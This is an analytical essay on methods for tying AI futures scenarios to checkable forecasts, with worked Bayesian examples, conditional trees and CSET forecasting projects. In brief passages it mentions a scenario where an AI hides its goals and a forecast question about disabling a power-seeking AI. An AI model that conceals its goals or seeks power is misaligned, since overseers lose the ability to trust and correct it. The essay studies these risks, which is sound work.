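### What two vivid accounts leave out

Each account combines several claims, some of which could prove true while others prove false. In *AI 2027*, AI research accelerates suddenly, one company has a clear lead, the AI hides its goals, and China is close behind. If each of these can be true or false, there are 16 possible futures, and the story follows one of them until it splits into different endings. Events have already produced a different mix. If METR is right, research is accelerating even faster than in the story, but the leading companies were almost level when Lifland and Kokotajlo checked.

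A mixed future could be as important as either extreme. In the "power in the laboratory" scenario from the labour ministry's grid, for example, AI advances quickly but most offices change slowly. Someone who treats the two accounts as the only options may see slow change in her own office and conclude that *AI 2027* is wrong.

Detailed stories also feel more likely than they are, as the conjunction fallacy shows, so two vivid accounts can lead readers to underestimate the probability of futures that no one has described in detail. Hearing people argue for weeks about which account is right could make this worse, because readers may start to treat the two as the only possibilities.

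Other writers have tried to describe what the two accounts omit. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) criticises forecasters who imagine AGI dissolving human institutions, and offers a third way of thinking about AI. *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026), a talk about AI in education, rejects the word "normal" itself. Schools and workplaces might turn AI down because they don't want it, rather than because they are slow to adapt. This possibility is easy to miss when the argument is only about speed.

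The AI Futures Project has since published another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, and now calls for companies to pause or slow down, ideally followed by an international agreement. With such a slowdown, the next few years might look much like *AI as Normal Technology*, with gradual progress and cautious adoption, even if the technology could advance as quickly as in *AI 2027*. The slower pace would then result from a political decision that governments or companies could reverse.

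## Tying scenarios to forecasts that can be checked

Most of the predictions for 2025 in *AI 2027* were also consistent with the rival account, so their accuracy is little evidence about which account is right. To use events to distinguish the two, people have to decide in advance which events are more likely under one account than the other, and by how much.

In *A Better Crystal Ball*, a Foreign Affairs article, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) proposed using scenarios to choose forecasting questions, and the forecasts to judge which scenario is becoming more likely. They think scenario planning and forecasting have opposite weaknesses. Planners who have imagined China rising, collapsing and everything in between can't tell which future to prepare for. Forecasters can estimate the chance that a clash with China's navy will kill two Americans by December, but a policymaker wants to know how threatening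 China will be in 20 years.

### Clusters of short-term questions

Each question must pass what Scoblic and Tetlock call the clairvoyance test, meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking for clarification. The question of whether I will marry Jane Smith by this time next year passes, but "Will I fall in love?" does not.

Their example uses four scenarios that RAND wrote for China in 2050, from "Triumphant China" to "Imploding China". Signs of triumph would include China taking the island of Itu Aba from Taiwan by the end of 2020, its economy growing by over 10% in 2023, and its state television network overtaking Voice of America among African viewers. If the forecast probabilities of such events all moved in the same direction, the United States might reconsider its strategy before any of them happened.

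The growth question shows how hard it is to choose good signals. China's economy grew by about 5% in 2023, but growth above 10% would have been surprising even if the country were on its way to triumph. If the chance of such growth was 4% in the triumph scenario and 1% in the others, the answer "no" is hardly evidence against the triumph scenario.

Intelligence agencies have watched for warning signs, such as large troop movements, since the 1960s. Scoblic and Tetlock point out two problems with this. People who have imagined a scenario tend to see evidence for it, and a study of nearly two million State Department cables from the 1970s found that diplomats were often bad at judging which events would matter to history. Precise questions leave less room for the first bias, and a varied set of questions reduces the effect of one bad signal. But analysts still have to choose the questions,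 and if diplomats often misjudged which events mattered as they happened, analysts may do no better at picking them in advance.

### From a scenario to a question

In 2026, Anca Agachi and Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen of RAND and Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus turned the idea into a procedure called integrated strategic forecasting. It has five steps:

1. Agree on the issue, the period and who will use the results.
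2. Write scenarios, break them down into drivers and signals, and turn the signals into questions with clear answers, keeping those that would be most informative.
3. Arrange the questions on a map that links each one to its signal and driver.
4. Collect forecasts and use them, along with the forecasters' reasons, to update the scenarios. Reconsider a scenario when an answer contradicts one of its main assumptions.
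5. Brief policymakers, then repeat the process in time with their planning cycle.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) defines a driver as something that directly influences the issue, and a signal as a specific event or measurement that shows how a driver is changing.

One of the method's example questions is how the AI landscape will change now that companies sell agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, as desktop products. Even a clairvoyant couldn't answer that, because "change" could mean almost anything. As an invented illustration, one driver might be how much employers trust agents, and a signal might be what companies let agents do unsupervised. A usable question would then be whether at least 100 of the 500 largest US companies will let agents send emails without human approval by the end of 2027.

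That question has a clear answer, but it is much narrower than the one the group started with. A company could forbid agents from sending emails and still use them to replace half its clerks, so each driver needs several questions.

### How far a signal should move the weights

Suppose a forecaster gives a weight of 40% to a fast scenario for office work and 60% to a gradual one. Each scenario has to cover a broad family of futures, since any exact story has almost no chance of coming true. As a signal, she watches for a large bank to announce by the end of 2027 that AI agents do most of its clerical work. She gives this a 60% chance in the fast scenario and 20% in the gradual one. If a bank announces this, she uses Bayes' theorem to update the weights. She multiplies each scenario's weight by the chance of the signal in that scenario, then rescales the results to total 100%.

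| Scenario | Weight before | Chance of the signal | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 40% | 60% | 24% | 67% |
| Gradual | 60% | 20% | 12% | 33% |

If the deadline passes without an announcement, the weight on the fast scenario falls to 25%. How much a signal shifts the weights depends only on the ratio between its chances in the two scenarios, which is three to one for an announcement. A signal with a 90% chance in the fast scenario and an 80% chance in the gradual one would raise the fast scenario's weight from 40% to only 43%, even if it made dramatic headlines.

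She can also learn something before the deadline. Her own numbers imply that the announcement has a 36% chance (24% + 12%). If forecasters she trusts put it at 50%, her weight on the fast scenario should rise to

0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 25% ≈ 46%,

assuming that whatever persuaded them tells her nothing else about the scenarios. If they say 10%, it should fall to 29%. This is the early warning that Scoblic and Tetlock want. But she must not count the same news again later. When the bank makes its announcement, she should move to 67%. If she applies the whole update to her new weight of 46%, she will end up at 72%.

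### A future that fits neither story

Two scenarios seldom cover everything that could happen, so suppose she reserves 20% for "neither" and divides the rest in the same ratio as before, with 32% for fast and 48% for gradual. She now also needs to estimate how likely the bank's announcement would be if neither scenario were true. If she says 40%, the announcement moves her to 52% fast, 26% gradual and 22% neither. If she says 90%, it moves her to 41%, 21% and 38%. The fast scenario is about twice as likely as the gradual one in both cases, but in the second its probability is below 50%.

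The third option matters most when an event is unlikely under both scenarios. Suppose Congress bans companies from using agents for office work, which she had given a 5% chance under each scenario and a 40% chance under "neither". With only two scenarios, her weights stay at 40% and 60%. With the third option, the weight on "neither" rises from 20% to 67%.

These numbers are hard to choose well because "neither" covers many different futures, including a ban, a war, an economic collapse and some that nobody has thought of. The signal may be likely in some of them and impossible in others. But leaving "neither" out is worse, because the weights on the two stories then add up to 100% even if both stories are badly wrong.

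### Counting the same evidence twice

Now suppose that an insurance company makes the same announcement as the bank. Taken alone, this signal also has a 60% chance in the fast scenario and 20% in the gradual one. If she goes back to two scenarios and treats the announcements as independent, her weight on the fast scenario rises to

(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 86%.

But both companies use the same software, so if it works for the bank it will probably work for the insurer. Once the bank has succeeded, the insurer may have a 90% chance of doing so in the fast scenario and 80% in the gradual one. The correct weight is then

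(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 69%.

The second announcement should have raised her estimate by two points, but she raised it by 19. If she treated ten such signals as independent, her estimate would go from 40% to over 99.99%.

This mistake is easy to make with AI, because one new model can raise the scores on a dozen tests in the same week. Scoblic and Tetlock compare a good cluster to a portfolio of investments that don't rise and fall together. For AI, that means combining test scores with signals like hours of use at work, court decisions and insurance prices. It also means asking how likely each new signal is, given those that have already appeared.

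### Finding signals that matter

A conditional tree starts with an event that could happen soon, branches on whether it does, and ends with the probability of a distant outcome on each branch. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with made-up numbers. Their tree branches first on whether AI will score over 70% on a programming test by 2030, then on whether the world economy will grow by over 15% a year by 2045. Combining the branches gives a 13% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 if it passes the programming test, and about 1% if it doesn't. Branching on whether the Red Sox win the World Series would not help forecasters, because the result wouldn't change the probability of catastrophe.

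They rate a question by its evidence ratio:

evidence ratio = |average forecast if yes − average forecast if no| / average spread of forecasts within each branch

If forecasters average 30% after a yes and 10% after a no, and their forecasts have a standard deviation of 8 points on each branch, the ratio is 20 divided by 8, or 2.5. (A tiny constant in the denominator keeps it from being zero.) The ratio is higher for questions that forecasters agree about, though they may all be wrong. It also doesn't account for how likely the event is. Karger and colleagues warn that a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly change people's forecasts of extinction, but is far too unlikely to be a useful signal.

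The Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional trees on AI risk. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024), it interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees estimated the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. They then named events, usually at three successive dates, that they thought had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change their estimate a lot. Staff turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then rated each question's value of information, meaning how much they expected its answer to change their own forecast.

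These are the five highest-rated questions from the comparison with popular forecasting-site questions, along with the best of the popular questions. Each figure is the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that she would expect the answer to remove.

| Question | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| Does AI cause deaths on a large scale, with an ineffective response? | 6.34% |
| Do AI systems deprive many people of money, votes or freedom of movement? | 3.55% |
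| How much revenue does deep learning, the main method behind modern AI, bring in? | 1.68% |
| Do developers have to disable an AI that seeks power, at a cost of over $5 million? | 1.59% |
| Does it become feasible to make a pathogen that could cause extinction? | 1.37% |
| Best popular question: do researchers learn to align AI far more capable than people? | 0.28% |

Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). The popular questions were a weak comparison, though, because people on forecasting sites choose questions that interest them, whether or not the answers bear on extinction. The forecasters also spent at most a minute on each question.

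A bigger problem is that the most informative question is whether AI will kill people on a large scale. Once that has happened, a government will already know that AI is dangerous. People designing a warning system should also consider how much time a signal leaves to act, and a less informative question that is answered sooner would often be more useful.

The ratings also record what people say would change their minds, which may not be what precedes a catastrophe. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking from 2030 whether forecasters change their estimates as they said they would. That would show whether forecasters are consistent, but not whether they chose the right signals.

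### Asking separately for the evidence on each side

This arithmetic requires probabilities, and some people doubt that experts can give meaningful ones. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes also asking experts how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

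Lohn explains the idea with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence for rolling a star is 1/6, which he calls belief. The evidence against it is 2/6, which leaves a plausibility of 4/6, because the three hidden sides could all have stars. The gap between belief and plausibility is ignorance. Lohn calculates probability from the known sides alone:

probability = evidence for / (evidence for + evidence against) = (1/6) / (1/6 + 2/6) = 1/3.

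This can show that two people disagree about something unexpected. In the institute's 2023 debate project, the sceptics put the risk of catastrophe at about 0.1% and the concerned group put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could think the evidence for catastrophe is equally weak, at 0.05%. The sceptics would then see strong evidence against it (49.95%), while the concerned group would see almost none (0.15%) and be almost completely ignorant. Nobody asked the participants whether they saw it this way, so this is only a possibility, but it is worth checking. If it is true, safety researchers would make more progress by discussing the sceptics' reasons for feeling safe than by adding to their own reasons for worry.

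The two questions also suit opposed scenarios, because weak evidence for a fast future isn't evidence for a gradual one. But the resulting probabilities depend heavily on how ignorance is treated. In the example, the concerned group gets 25% by ignoring the 99.8% of the question about which they know nothing. If they divided that 99.8% equally between the two outcomes, they would get almost 50%.

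Combining experts' beliefs is even harder. Suppose one expert assigns 15% to catastrophe and another assigns 20%. If both leave the remainder unassigned because they don't know what will happen, their combined belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%, and its plausibility is 100%. If both instead assign the remainder to safety, their combined belief in catastrophe is 4.2% by one standard rule and 3% by another. These rules assume the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn recommends a method more like averaging. He admits that the variety of rules and their sometimes strange results are an important shortcoming.

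A range from 3% to 32% also can't be given a Brier score, so nobody could learn from experience which experts to trust. Lohn replies that the main aim is to communicate risk better, not to measure it more accurately. His two questions are worth asking for that reason, but forecasters should still give a single probability.

### Three scenarios for 2025

CSET had already tried to link scenarios to forecasts in 2020 on Foretell, a public site with about 1,000 registered forecasters. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) described three futures for 2025 in *Future Indices*. In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", AI booms while relations between the United States and China worsen. In "Virtually Integrated", AI booms and relations improve. In "Domestic & Securitized", AI companies decline and relations worsen. Page, Aiken and Murdick left out the fourth combination, in which AI companies decline and relations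 improve, as unlikely.

They then compared the crowd's forecasts with projections of past trends. For example, the crowd expected trade between the two countries to be $505 billion in 2021, $142 billion below the projection. Dividing that gap by the width of the projection's 95% range, $156 billion, shows that the forecast departed from the trend by 0.9. In the table, a plus means a rise favours the scenario, a minus means a rise counts against the scenario, and a blank means a rise does neither.

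| Trend | Departure | Tense | Integrated | Domestic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China tensions | 0.6 | + | − | + |
| Military spending on AI research | 0.2 | + | − | + |
| Commercial spending on AI research | 0.2 | + | + | − |
| Migration of skilled workers | −0.3 | | + | − |
| Remote technology jobs | 5.2 | | + | − |

Page and colleagues concluded that the two futures with rising tensions, "Tense" and "Domestic", were the most likely and were close in likelihood, with commercial spending slightly favouring "Tense". Two other trends also help to compare them, because they are evidence about "Domestic" but not "Tense". The slight fall in migration supported "Domestic", while the huge rise in remote jobs counted against it. They chose not to add up the departures for each scenario, because they thought this would magnify any errors in how they had chosen and weighted the trends. They were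 right to be careful, because simple addition gives 1.0 for "Tense", −4.3 for "Domestic" and 4.3 for "Integrated", so the jump in remote work would have made the friendliest future look by far the most likely.

By 2025 AI was booming and US-China relations were tense, so one of their two favoured scenarios came closest. This is weak evidence for the method, because they had picked two of the three scenarios. The calculation also measures how surprising a trend is, but it should measure how much more likely the trend is in one scenario than in another. Remote work, for example, grew surprisingly fast in 2020, but the pandemic would have caused that whatever happened between the US and China.

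A later CSET project used forecasts to find out why people disagreed. For *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement*, Page (2021) asked 17 people with a professional interest in the US military's relationship with Silicon Valley how it would change. Ten expected it to improve and seven didn't. The two groups' forecasts differed significantly on three of 19 measures: public confidence in the military, the revenue of big technology companies and the value of their military contracts. A crowd of nearly 400 forecasters sided with the less optimistic group on all three. But about one of 19 comparisons would look significant by chance, and Page didn't test whether anyone changed their mind after seeing the crowd's forecasts.

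### Excuses and distant endings

Even well-chosen signals can't help a forecaster who reinterprets them afterwards. When the bank's deadline passes without an announcement, her weight on the fast scenario should fall from 40% to 25%. But she may tell herself that banks are unusually cautious, and that the announcement only ever had a 20% chance in the fast scenario, the same as in the gradual one. She then stays at 40%. Her explanation may be correct. To guard against making excuses, she should write down the probability of an announcement in each scenario before the deadline, and let someone who favours the other scenario check both numbers. If she later changes one, she should also say which future signals the change affects.

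Short-term signals may also be weak evidence of how a scenario ends. Suppose the bank's announcement has raised the probability she gives the fast scenario to 67%, but only half of the futures that look fast in 2027 lead to AI transforming society by 2035. She should then put the chance of reaching that outcome by the fast route at 33%. No amount of evidence from 2027 can show her whether half is the right share. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how quickly the link between near and distant events fades. Scoblic and Tetlock say that even the best forecasters do little better than chance when forecasting three to five years ahead. They hope to get around this limit by asking new short-term questions as time passes, which works if the scenarios diverge early but not if they look alike until shortly before the end.

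### What proponents offer instead of a trial

No published trial seems to have tested whether combining scenarios and forecasts improves judgment more than using either alone. Proponents mostly rely on the record of forecasting by itself. CSET checked the first 16 Foretell trend questions to be resolved and found that the crowd had beaten simple projections of past data. CSET's *Crowd outperforms projections from historical data in early results* notes that some questions still accepted forecasts during the period they covered, so forecasters may have seen part of the answer. Even without this problem, the result would only have shown that people can forecast the signals, not that the signals pointed to the right scenario.

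Foretell later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has closed. Its archive covers 298 scored questions and 3,433 forecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts, promotes Scoblic and Tetlock's article alongside its own monitoring tool. Its commercial interest in the idea is a reason to want independent evidence, though not a reason to reject the idea.

There is also little evidence that officials would use the results. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* says that nobody has enough research or experience to know whether forecasting can become part of policymaking. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Collaborative Intelligence*, recommends that US intelligence agencies review how forecasts affect decisions and their outcomes.

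Karger and colleagues suggest a randomised trial in which some policymakers see forecasts from carefully built trees and others see an unplanned collection of questions. They predict that the first group will change their views faster. But people can also change their views quickly in the wrong direction, for example by counting the bank and the insurer as independent evidence. A better trial would randomly give analysts scenarios, forecasts or both, then score their probabilities on new questions outside the cluster. Another group should get both and also be taught the arithmetic, since analysts could draw the wrong conclusion even from excellent signals.
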